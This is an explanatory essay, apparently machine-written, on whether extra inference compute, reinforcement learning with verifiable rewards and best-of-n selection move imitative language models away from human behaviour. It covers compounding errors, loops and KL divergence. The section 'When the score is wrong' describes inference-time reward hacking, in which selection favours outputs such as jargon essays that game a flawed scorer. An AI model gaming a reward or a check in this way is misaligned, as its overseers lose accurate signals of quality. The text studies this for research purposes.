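# Does extra inference compute push human-imitating AI models outside human behaviour?

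## What do "imitative model", "inference compute" and "outside human behaviour" mean?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the ways a piece of text might continue. Developers train one by adjusting its numerical parameters until it predicts human writing well. People then use it to produce new text, which resembles human writing because it is generated from those predictions. Since about 2022, developers have learned that a trained model often gives better answers when it runs for longer, whether by writing out its working, attempting a problem many times, or checking its own drafts. The computation a model does when it is used, rather than when it is trained, is called inference compute or test-time compute. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems do what people intend, disagree about whether a model still behaves like the people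 it learned from when it is given far more inference compute than a quick reply needs.

Alignment researchers care about this resemblance to people because it is part of why they trust these systems. In *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on why he expects alignment to be hard, Steven Byrnes (2025) attributes the competent behaviour of today's language models largely to imitation, and expects that of later, brain-like systems to come from learning from reward. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced imitator of people would probably not cause human extinction, since no human has ever taken total control of humanity and a program that did so would be a very poor imitation of one. If longer thinking, search or further training makes a model less like a person, it also weakens this reason for trusting the model.

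### From prediction to imitation

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Given the text so far, a model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. During training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss. A model achieves the lowest possible average loss on human text when its probabilities match the human distribution, meaning the probabilities with which people would produce each possible text or action in a given situation.

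This predictor can generate text through sampling, in which software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. If people continue "I take my coffee with" with "milk" 60% of the time, a perfect predictor sampled a thousand times will produce "milk" about 600 times. An imitative model is one that has learned to predict what people write or do, and that people use by sampling from its predictions.

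Users often adjust the model's token probabilities with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour the most likely tokens. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI in *Olmo 3*. They used a temperature of 0.6 for their standard tests of the finished models.

Predicting what people write is a different task from being a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play that person's mistakes without necessarily being as prone to them herself. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, had 60 people make 18,530 guesses at the next token of web text. The people were right 29% of the time and GPT-3 was right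 56% of the time. Even a model with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, beat every participant. Part of the gap may come from how models split words into tokens, since it narrowed considerably on tokens that were whole words. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that it proves something about the training task but leaves open what kind of thing the trained model is. That seems right, so "imitative" is best taken as a description of the output. The process that produces the output may be quite unlike human thought from the start.

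### Base models and reasoning models

A base model is a language model that has been trained on text but has not yet had any reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. It is the closest thing to a pure imitator that developers make, though it is no longer very pure. The Olmo 3 base model was first trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages but also from sources such as scientific papers and computer code. It was then trained on a further 100 billion tokens. According to figures from Ettinger and colleagues, other models had written or rewritten more than half of these, and about 8% were "thinking traces", the step-by-step working that reasoning models produce. So a current base model has already been trained to imitate some machine-written text, although this second batch makes up less than 2% of Olmo 3's training data.

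A reasoning model has had further training to write a long chain of thought, which is text it writes for itself before it answers. This training usually uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces to two 2024 papers, DeepSeekMath and Tülu 3. The model samples a group of responses to a problem, and a checker scores each one. For mathematics, the checker compares the final answer with a known one and returns 1 or 0. For code, it runs a set of tests. The score does not depend on whether a person would have written the chain of thought. Training then raises the probability of responses that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of the others.

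*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) applied this directly to a base model, without first training it on human demonstrations of reasoning. The reward depended only on the correctness of the answer and its format. During training, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer although length was not rewarded. The company's researchers left out human demonstrations deliberately, writing that models which copy human thought cannot explore "superior, non-human-like reasoning pathways". The model's chains of thought were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so for the main release the company added several thousand training examples of conversational, more human reasoning.

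Reinforcement learning and extra inference compute are usually used together, but they can be separated. A base model will write a chain of thought if the prompt contains examples of one, or just the words "Let's think step by step". A reasoning model will answer immediately if the software fills in an empty thinking section for it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) used this method to separate the effect of the trained weights from the effect of the written reasoning. Comparing a base model's quick reply with a reasoning model's long one can't separate these effects, because both the training and the inference compute differ. Olmo 3 is useful here because several separate lines of later training start from the same base model, as *Represented but misread* (2026) notes. One of them, RL-Zero, applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

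### Ways to spend inference compute

A great deal of the text on the internet took somebody hours or days to write. The model has to predict it on the fly, with a fixed number of internal steps for each token. Extra inference compute gives a model some of the time that the human writer had, and there are several ways to spend it:

- A longer chain of thought. The model writes intermediate steps and then an answer that depends on them. In symbols, the probability of answer y to question x is the sum, over every possible chain z, of P(z given x) × P(y given x and z). Nobody can compute that sum, so the software normally samples a single chain.
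- Many samples with selection. In best-of-n, the software draws n samples and keeps the one that a score ranks highest. The score may come from a separate checking program or from the model itself, as *Scaling Up, Speeding Up* (2025) notes. In majority voting, the commonest final answer wins.
- Self-critique. The model reads its own draft, looks for faults and writes another.
- Tree search. The software keeps several partial solutions alive, scores them, extends the promising ones and abandons the rest.
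- Many cooperating copies. In the method called multi-agent debate, for instance, which *RE-TRAC* (2026) describes, separate instances of a model criticise and refine one another's answers.

In Scientific American's *Do Chatbots Just Need More Time to 'Think'?*, the MIT computer scientist Jacob Andreas says that inference-compute techniques all do extra computation at test time and "share basically no other technical features". For imitation, it matters especially whether a technique uses a score to choose which samples to keep. In a plain chain of thought, every token is still drawn from the model's own predictions. When a score is used to select samples, the output also depends on that score, which may have nothing to do with people.

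Majority voting shows the effect of inference compute alone, because the model's weights stay the same. DeepSeek's model scored 77.9% on the AIME, and 86.7% when the researchers took a vote among its answers. But more computation does not always help. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared methods across eight models and more than 30 billion generated tokens. Beam search, which keeps the N most probable partial answers as it goes, made some reasoning models much worse once N passed 2. On hard problems, Qwen3-32B's longer chains were right 45% of the time and its shorter ones 22%, while DeepSeek-R1's longer chains were right 48% of the time and its shorter ones 61%. Agarwal and colleagues attributed this difference to how developers had trained the models. Knowing only that a model used more inference compute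 is therefore not enough to predict much about its accuracy or human-likeness.

### Four senses of "outside human behaviour"

People who say that a model has left human behaviour behind may mean any of four things:

- Improbable text: text that people would be very unlikely to write, such as a shopping list with "milk" on it forty times in a row.
- Unreached results: results that nobody has reached, such as a plan for fitting the contents of a certain flat into one van when every removal crew so far has needed two.
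- Unreadable reasoning: working that people cannot follow. Seven friends receive a correctly divided restaurant bill, with the arithmetic above the total in symbols that none of them can decode.
- Unhuman choices: choices or motives unlike people's, such as those of a babysitter who leaves a crying child alone in order to finish alphabetising the bookshelf.

An output can easily be outside human behaviour in one sense and inside it in the others. The loading plan is new, but any removal crew could follow it once somebody drew it on paper, and wanting to save a trip is a common human motive. The working behind the bill is opaque, but any of the friends could have reached the same total with a calculator. The babysitter could still send the parents a cheerful, well-spelt message about the bookshelf in ordinary English. In Yudkowsky's essay, somebody asked to make up random words says "Morvelkainen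 bloombla ringa mongo". Almost nobody else would ever produce that string, but nothing else about it is strange, because the person had an ordinary reason for saying it.

Every long text is improbable. Any particular sequence of 200 coin tosses, for example, has a probability of less than one in 10^60. Here, "improbable" means that the human distribution gives a text much less probability than it gives to the things people typically write in the same situation. The situation includes who is writing. A line of tensor algebra that would be routine in a physics paper would be very odd in a teenager's diary.

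Doing better than most people is also not enough to count as "unreached". DeepSeek's model scored well above the average human competitor on the AIME, but the people who set the problems already knew the answers, so nothing it found was new.

### Measuring the distance

For improbable text there is a standard measure, the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which gives the distance of one probability distribution from another. For distributions P and Q it is

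KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where the sum runs over every possible output x. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose people answer a question with A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, while a model gives each answer half the time. Then KL(model, human) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80, or about 0.51 nats. This is the average evidence an observer gets from one of the model's answers when trying to tell the model from a person. Evidence of 0.51 nats multiplies the odds that the answers come from the model by about 1.7. Evidence from independent answers adds up, so ten answers typically multiply the odds by about 165.

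Swapping the two distributions gives a different result, KL(human, model) = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats. The difference is small here but can be infinite. If a model always answers A, KL(model, human) is only 0.11, because people often say A, but KL(human, model) is infinite, because people sometimes say B and the model never does. If a model instead copies people 99% of the time and otherwise answers C, which no person ever says, KL(human, model) is just 0.01, while KL(model, human) is infinite. KL(model, human) therefore penalises a model for doing what people never do, while KL(human, model) penalises it for leaving out what people sometimes do.

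Developers use both orders, at different stages. Many versions of RLVR penalise the model for straying from a reference model by subtracting from its reward. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) writes the combined reward as v(y, a) − β × KL(model, reference), where v is the checker's verdict on response y given the known answer a, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model in training comes first, so the penalty falls on outputs that are improbable under the reference. The penalty can be weak or absent. DeepSeek-AI set β at 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, and the Olmo 3 team dropped the penalty altogether, partly because doing so "allows less-restricted policy updates".

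Training on text uses the other order. The average loss on human writing equals KL(human, model) plus a fixed amount that comes from people's unpredictability. A base model's loss therefore rises sharply if it rules out a token that people do write, but very little if it keeps a small probability on tokens that they never would. In the example with answer C, being inhuman one time in a hundred adds only 0.01 nats to the loss.

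## Does a model drift from human text simply by running longer?

A model that imitated people perfectly would not drift from human text, however long it ran. The probability that a person writes a given text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. If a model has all of these conditional probabilities right, their product is also right, so the model produces every possible text as often as people would. An odd opening would not cause drift either, because the model's predictions after it would also match those of people.

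Length can therefore take a model away from human text in only two ways. The model's probabilities may contain errors, which have more chances to affect a longer text. Or the text may be so long that there is no human writing to compare it with. A reasoning model can spend tens of thousands of tokens on one mathematics problem. People seldom write down that much of their thinking, and they usually tidy it up before publishing. At that length the training data barely constrain the model, and it is hard to say what a person would have written. Most of the research is about errors.

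### How small errors compound

Researchers met this problem early, when they built programs to imitate human drivers. Recordings of a good driver mostly show the road from the middle of the lane. If a program trained on them makes a small steering error, the car moves towards the kerb, a position the recordings rarely show, so another error becomes more likely. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model trained on and those in which people use it.

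In 2010 Stéphane Ross and J. Andrew Bagnell worked out how much an imitator's mistakes can accumulate. Suppose a program imitates an expert for T steps and, in the situations the expert gets into, chooses a different action with probability ε. The chance that it makes its first mistake at any given step is at most ε. In the worst case it never recovers and errs at every remaining step, which is about T/2 steps on average. Since the first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, the expected number of mistakes is around εT²/2, and the theorem gives εT² as an upper limit. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the program would make 0.1 mistakes on average if it always stayed in the expert's situations, but the theorem allows up to 10 when the program's own actions determine which situations it gets into.

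Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example from Kääriäinen in which mistakes really do grow like this. It works out the same as a program that has to keep repeating the previous symbol, a 0 or a 1, and writes the wrong one with probability ε. One slip makes every later symbol wrong until another slip flips them back. The expected number of wrong symbols is

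T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)) / (4ε) + 1/2,

which comes to about 4.7 for the numbers above.

In their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), the program acts, and the expert then says what to do in each situation it got into. The program trains on these answers together with the old data, and the cycle repeats. If ε is now the error rate in the program's own situations, the extra penalty is at most uεT, where u is the largest penalty that one wrong action can add when the expert takes over straight afterwards. An expert driver can usually steer back into the lane within a few steps, so u is small and the penalty grows only in proportion to T. If one mistake is fatal, u can be as large as T, and DAgger brings no improvement.

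Ordinary training on text includes no such correction. A base model trains only on other writers' text, which doesn't show how a person would continue the model's own unfinished drafts. RLVR does train a model on its own text, but with a checker in place of the expert. The model learns to get back to answers that pass the check, which may be quite different from what a person would write.

### LeCun's (1 − e)^n argument

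Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has drawn the more drastic conclusion that autoregressive models, which write token by token, become exponentially less likely to be correct as their answers get longer. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and the model never recovers from one, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. With e = 0.001, that is 37% for 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for 10,000. Halving e only doubles the answer length at which the model has a given chance of being correct. LeCun presented the argument at a New York University debate in 2023, and he was still saying at the university in September 2025 that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

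More hopefully, the same formula also implies that a small gain in per-step accuracy can make much longer tasks feasible. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves it for length and finds that a model with accuracy p per step completes a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s. At 99.9% accuracy, the model has an even chance of finishing 693 steps. At 99.99%, it has the same chance of finishing about 6,900, though a short test would hardly detect the improvement in accuracy.

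LeCun's argument is about correctness, not human-likeness. A perfect imitator of someone who makes one uncorrected slip per thousand words would follow the same curve, yet its text would be entirely human-like. The argument matters for imitation only if the model makes errors that people wouldn't make, or would notice and correct.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. LeCun called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview (Sawtell-Rickson, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, 2025). *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) proposes that errors are concentrated in a few "key" tokens on which the rest of the text depends. If k of the n tokens are key, the probability that the whole text is correct is (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k), where e_key is the error rate for key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate for the others. A follow-up, *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), puts the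 share of key tokens at 5–10%.

However, concentrating the errors in key tokens isn't enough to make long texts likely to succeed. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 tokens are key and that these contain all the errors. To keep the overall error rate at 0.001, each key token must go wrong 2% of the time, and 0.98^500 is about 0.004%, almost the same as before. The conclusion changes only if the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text. If only 100 of the 10,000 tokens were key, and each still went wrong 2% of the time, the success rate would be 13%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* assumes this slower growth, and its case depends heavily on it.

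### What a low training loss guarantees

Language models train on log loss, which adds up over the tokens of a text. KL(human, model) for a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over human writing. A model that diverges by 0.001 nats per token diverges by 0.1 nats over 100 tokens and by 100 nats over 100,000.

Pinsker's inequality uses this sum to limit the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. This distance is at most √(KL/2), or 0.22 for a divergence of 0.1 nats. So if 1% of people's 100-token texts end in gibberish, at most about 23% of the model's do. At 2,000 tokens, the divergence is 2 nats and the limit reaches 1, which holds for any two distributions. The model may still write like a person at 100,000 tokens, but its average loss doesn't guarantee it.

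A loss measured on human text can limit how far a model drifts when it continues from its own output, because total variation compares finished texts. The model writes its finished texts by feeding its own tokens back in, so they already include the effects of any earlier errors. Total variation is also symmetric, so a limit derived from human texts applies equally to the model's.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses a similar idea to revise the older result. If an expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the expert and the imitator are in the same situation until they first disagree. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether the expert or the imitator is in control, so errors measured on the expert's runs carry over to the imitator's without an extra factor of T.

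Foster and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the squared Hellinger distance between whole runs of the expert and the imitator is at most 2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n, where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of candidate models. This distance is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that do not overlap. The length of a run does not appear in the formula.

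This is consistent with the sum in which 0.001 nats per token became 100 nats, because that sum assumed a constant error per token. In the theorem, the error per step shrinks as runs get longer, because longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, and the total stays about the same. This holds only at lengths the model has trained on, so the theorem gives no assurance about hundred-thousand-token texts from a model trained on thousand-token ones. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that imitators did no worse, relative to the expert, as runs got longer. A simplified test on text gave a similar but less clear-cut result.

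The theorem also assumes that one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly, which is hardly plausible when the model is a neural network and the expert is all of human writing. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, drop this assumption and find that error can again grow with length. They construct cases with texts of H tokens where the best available model is at a squared distance of ε² from the true distribution, but next-token training selects one at a squared distance of about ε²H. With ε² = 0.0001, the selected model could be slightly off at 100 tokens and badly off at 10,000. They prove that every training method that sums a per-token loss has this weakness in the worst case. Other methods avoid it in principle but need too much computation to be practical.

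### Measurements on long texts

*Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes a worst case, in which a model writes exactly like people but has a 1-in-1,000 chance, at each word, of switching to random words for good. Its loss on human text is only about 0.001 nats per word worse than a perfect model's, but about 63% of its thousand-word texts end in random words. Experiments are needed to find out how close real models come to this.

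Braverman and colleagues measured entropy, the average uncertainty about the next word, in the long outputs of several models and found that the text became more random the longer the models ran. GPT-2's uncertainty was about the same as choosing among 23.7 equally likely words on human text, and among 61.2 on its own long outputs.

Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on newer base models with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution and had it continue, up to a limit of 1,024 tokens. The models' loss on the human originals stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of their own continuations kept rising. Larger models did little better on prose. At the rate of improvement seen in some of the tests, making the gap between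 entropy and loss ten times smaller would take about ten billion times as much data. The gap shrank faster for code. Their explanation is that language has a very long tail of rare words and ideas. Sooner or later a model samples one it has seen only once or so, and then predicts poorly.

Users rarely see this, because developers suppress it. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature reduced the entropy, as did instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). But both also introduced a milder departure from human text by raising the loss on it, meaning that the models now gave too little probability to things people do write. Some of the largest instruction-tuned models ended up with too little entropy.

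An earlier study, *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), found much less cause for concern. It had a model continue either human text or its own, and scored the results. Starting from human text improved the main scores by less than 1%, and the gap barely changed as the opening grew from 20 to 60 tokens. Even after an opening of shuffled words, the model soon went back to fairly normal sentences. But 60 tokens is only a few sentences, and the scores mostly counted overlapping phrases, so the test could easily have missed a slow drift over a thousand tokens. The results of Cao and colleagues are therefore the better guide to long texts.

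### When a model reads its own mistakes

Entropy measures how random a text is, but a model can also make mistakes in orderly text. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with numbers. In each turn the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best of the first group they tested, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

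Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model added properly to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after 100 turns of correct history, but they too got worse when the history contained mistakes. So errors are not independent, and in this task earlier errors make later ones more likely, which makes LeCun's problem worse.

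We might expect an imitator to behave like this. In human writing, a page of wrong sums is good evidence that the next sum will be wrong too, so a model that predicts another error is accurately imitating a careless writer. But it is a poor imitation of any particular person doing the task, because people usually improve with practice, as Sinha and colleagues note.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3's reasoning models, which did equally well at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue a pattern, or they may have worked out each turn afresh because the software deletes their earlier reasoning. There is some evidence for both. Models without this training still did worse after past errors when prompted to write a chain of thought, which suggests that inference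 compute alone does not remove the effect. In support of the second reason, removing old turns from the conversation also helped models that do not reason at length.

### Loops

Another problem with length is that reasoning models sometimes repeat themselves indefinitely. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran open models on AIME problems and counted a response as looping if it contained the same long phrase at least 20 times. At temperature 0, where the software always takes the likeliest token, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of its responses and a related 32-billion-parameter model in 37%. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped 30% of the time, while the larger model whose reasoning it had learned to copy looped only 4% of the time. Perfect copying would have made the two rates about the same, so Pipis and colleagues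 attribute the gap to errors in learning.

They describe one way such errors produce a loop. Suppose the teacher takes the right next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. The student can't distinguish the right step from four others, so it splits the 70% evenly and gives each of the five 14%. Restating the fact, still at 30%, is now the most likely option, so at temperature 0 the student always chooses it. Each repetition then makes the next one more likely. A higher temperature mostly stops the looping, but the student's responses are still longer than the teacher's because the underlying errors remain.

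*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of 700 tasks that tend to cause loops, such as long division and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Base models and reasoning models were about equally likely to get stuck repeating digits. Repeated sentences were mainly a problem for reasoning models, with a rate of 1.7% for the base version of Qwen3-8B and 10.4% for the reasoning version. These loops often began when a model could not solve the problem and kept starting again with words like "But" and "Wait". The model repeated the same ideas before it began repeating sentences word for word, and then its uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero.

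A human is clearly unlikely to write a chain of thought that repeats one sentence until the software cuts it off. But long reasoning does not always cause looping. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, looped on 6.7% of these tasks without extended thinking and on 4.7% with it, and never on the AIME. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026), a study of reasoning in many languages, found that models with longer chains of thought also repeated themselves more. However, one small model in the study kept its reasoning short and varied on easy questions and wrote at length only on hard mathematics.

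### Does recovery break the argument?

LeCun's formula assumes that a model never recovers from an error. If a model instead goes wrong with probability e at each token and, once it has gone wrong, recovers with probability r at each token, then in the long run it is on track a fraction r/(e + r) of the time. With e = 0.001 and r = 0.01, this is 91%, and it stays there however long the text becomes. With the same e, LeCun's formula gives a 0.005% chance of still being on track at 10,000 tokens.

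Models may still make some errors they cannot undo. If these occur with probability d per token, the chance of avoiding them all over n tokens is (1 − d)^n, which is LeCun's formula with a lower error rate. At one such error per million tokens, 99% of 10,000-token texts would contain none, but only 37% of million-token texts would. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) bases its theory on this distinction, counting only errors after which the intended meaning cannot be recovered. Backtracking therefore defeats the argument as LeCun states it, but a limit remains that depends on how often models make errors they cannot undo.

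Many mistakes seem reversible. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) sampled new continuations from the last valid step before a failure, and some reached the right answer. But models do not always recover on their own. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models on responses that contained at least one detected failure. The reasoning models still reached the right answer two to three times as often on tasks that reward step-by-step computation, but the chat models recovered more often on a logic test called LogiQA2. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) found that in many of small models' failed attempts at the 2025 AIME, the model kept returning to a line of reasoning it had already rejected. With ordinary random sampling, this happened in 48% of failed attempts by a model with 1.5 billion parameters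 and 38% of those by a model with 7 billion.

Recovery also seems hard to learn from finished human work, which seldom shows the mistakes made along the way. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) reports that small models trained only on correct solutions did not learn to backtrack reliably. They also needed training on failed attempts, marked with the right point to return to. These attempts came from the models' own exploration, and a checking program identified them. If larger models are similar, their ability to reason at length without going wrong comes more from practice on their own mistakes than from imitating people.

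## How far can sampling many times and selecting take a human-trained model?

Developers can deliberately move a model's output away from its training text by drawing many samples and keeping only those that score well. The model's weights don't change, and it could have written every sample without selection, but selection changes how often each kind of answer reaches the user. The size of the change depends mainly on whether the software selects once, at the end, or repeatedly during generation.

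### One selection at the end

Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability p. Best-of-n can output this answer only if it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, at most np. If the model gives the answer once in a million tries, best-of-1,000 outputs it at most once in a thousand, even if it scores higher than every other answer. If p is zero, best-of-n never outputs the answer, however large n is.

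*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the full distribution of best-of-n outputs. Let F(y) be the probability that a random sample scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n samples scores no higher than y only if all n do, which has probability F(y)^n. If no two answers have the same score, best-of-n therefore outputs y with probability F(y)^n − F⁻(y)^n.

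This also limits the KL divergence between the selected answers and the original ones. If we replace each score by its percentile u, a single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the best of n has density n·u^(n−1). The divergence is then

∫ n·u^(n−1) × ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

with u running from 0 to 1. This is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 12.8 for n = 1,000,000. Researchers had often quoted the formula as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues prove that it is only an upper limit. If a model has just two possible answers and they are equally likely, for example, the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

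The 5.9 nats are a total for the whole text, whatever its length. An imitation error of 0.001 nats per token would add up to the same amount after 5,900 tokens. An observer who knew each answer's score could still often recognise a best-of-1,000 answer, since 5.9 nats of evidence multiplies the odds that an answer was selected this way by about 370. But if the model imitated people perfectly, best-of-1,000 would be like asking a thousand people and keeping the best reply, which might be unusually good but would still be one that a person could have written.

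A single round of sampling and selecting can still produce results that nobody has reached. If one attempt in a million produces a certain proof, three million attempts will include it 95% of the time, and a reliable proof checker will pick it out.

The software can also keep sampling until an answer passes a check. If a share w of the model's answers pass, this takes 1/w attempts on average and multiplies the probability of every passing answer by 1/w, so the user sees the model's own passing answers in their original proportions. Beirami and colleagues show that the divergence is exactly ln(1/w), or about 3 nats if 5% of answers pass. A safety proposal called the quantilizer relies on the same kind of limit.

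### Selection at every step

Software can also build a response in T steps, drawing n candidates at each step and keeping the best. Each selection can multiply the probability of a step by up to n, so T selections can multiply the probability of the whole response by up to n^T. For best-of-4 over 100 steps, this limit is 4^100, or about 10^60. The stepwise method generates only 400 candidate steps, while a single final selection would need about 10^60 complete samples to have the same limit.

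The limit on the KL divergence grows more slowly than the limit on the probability ratio, because each selection adds to the first and multiplies the second. Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL limit equals the limit for a single selection times the expected number of selections, which gives 64 nats in this example.

Selecting after each sentence can change a model's output much more than selecting among finished texts. Suppose a model writes letters of 100 sentences, each with an independent 10% chance of being a compliment, as in the letters it learned from, and the selection score favours compliments. An ordinary letter contains about 10 compliments, and the best of four finished letters contains about 13, which is well within the normal range. If the software instead draws four candidates for each sentence and keeps a compliment whenever there is one, each sentence has a 1 − 0.9^4,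 or 34%, chance of being a compliment, so the letter contains about 34. Without selection, the model would write a letter with that many less than once in ten billion tries. Almost nobody would send such a letter, even though each sentence in it is ordinary.

Stepwise selection doesn't always have such a large effect. In the middle of a calculation, the four candidates may be nearly identical, so choosing between them changes little. Reaching a correct answer also doesn't always require a large departure from the model's usual text. If half of the model's responses are correct, keeping only those gives a distribution that diverges from its usual one by 0.69 nats, however many steps the responses contain. Stepwise selection can diverge much further because it keeps choosing the highest-scoring candidate even when all four would have led to a correct answer. Beam search and the tree searches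 in game-playing programs also select in stages.

### When the score is wrong

Almost every score is a stand-in for something else, such as usefulness or correctness. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares best-of-n to an auction in which bidders estimate an item's value. The highest bidder has often overestimated it and so pays too much. Similarly, the sample with the highest score has often been scored too high.

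Suppose a marking program ranks most essays correctly but gives its top mark to a string of jargon, which the model writes once in 1,000 tries. Let the jargon have a quality of 0 and the other essays be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The jargon is absent from n samples with probability 0.999^n, and the best of n ordinary essays has an average quality of n/(n + 1). The selected essay therefore has an average quality of

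0.999^n × n/(n + 1).

This is 0.50 for a single sample and peaks at 0.94 when n is 31. At n = 1,000 it falls to 0.37, worse than with no selection, because the program now picks the jargon, an otherwise very rare fault, 63% of the time. That change requires a departure of less than 6 nats.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that this curve has a simple shape. If r(u) is the average true quality of samples at score percentile u, then quality under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. It can rise and then fall, as with the essays, or fall and then rise. They locate the turning point by solving

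∫ r(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0.

They also looked for the effect in practice by treating one reward model (a model trained to score responses) as the truth and training much smaller ones to copy its preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the training labels reversed. In some of these runs, true quality rose and then fell as n increased. In others, the small model's scores were so misleading that it was best not to select at all. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A pessimistic adjustment to the scores removed the fall in that test.

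Another remedy is to select less strictly. In soft best-of-n, the software picks one of the n samples at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so a larger λ makes the score count more. Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one prompt, after reversing the relation between score and quality for the top 5%. With a well-chosen λ, soft best-of-n beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% once n reached roughly 50. But choosing λ well requires some measurements of true quality.

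Selecting once at the end can exploit only faults that occur in complete samples. Selecting at each step can also build up faults that the model would almost never produce in one go, as it did with the compliments. The choice of score therefore matters more when the software applies it often.

Methods that do without a score can perform worse. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) compare models trained to copy successful solutions with methods that check the model's own attempts, either in training or by search. Their measure gives more credit the earlier a correct solution appears within a budget of H tokens. With n training examples, the copying method can fall short by order H/√n, while a simple checking method falls short by order H/n. If H and n are both 10,000, these shortfalls are 100 and 1, ignoring constants.

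The result holds only if correct solutions vary widely and the model has a reasonable chance of beating its average. A model trained to copy solutions then has to imitate slow ones as well as fast ones, while a method that checks attempts can favour the fast ones. In an experiment, best-of-n with a checker beat S1, a model trained to copy long reasoning, across a range of token budgets.

### Measuring reach with pass@k

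RLVR applies a checker during training instead of when the model is used. To test whether this gives a model new abilities, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems it solves in at least one of k attempts. If a single attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Pass@k is in effect the accuracy of best-of-k with a perfect checker.

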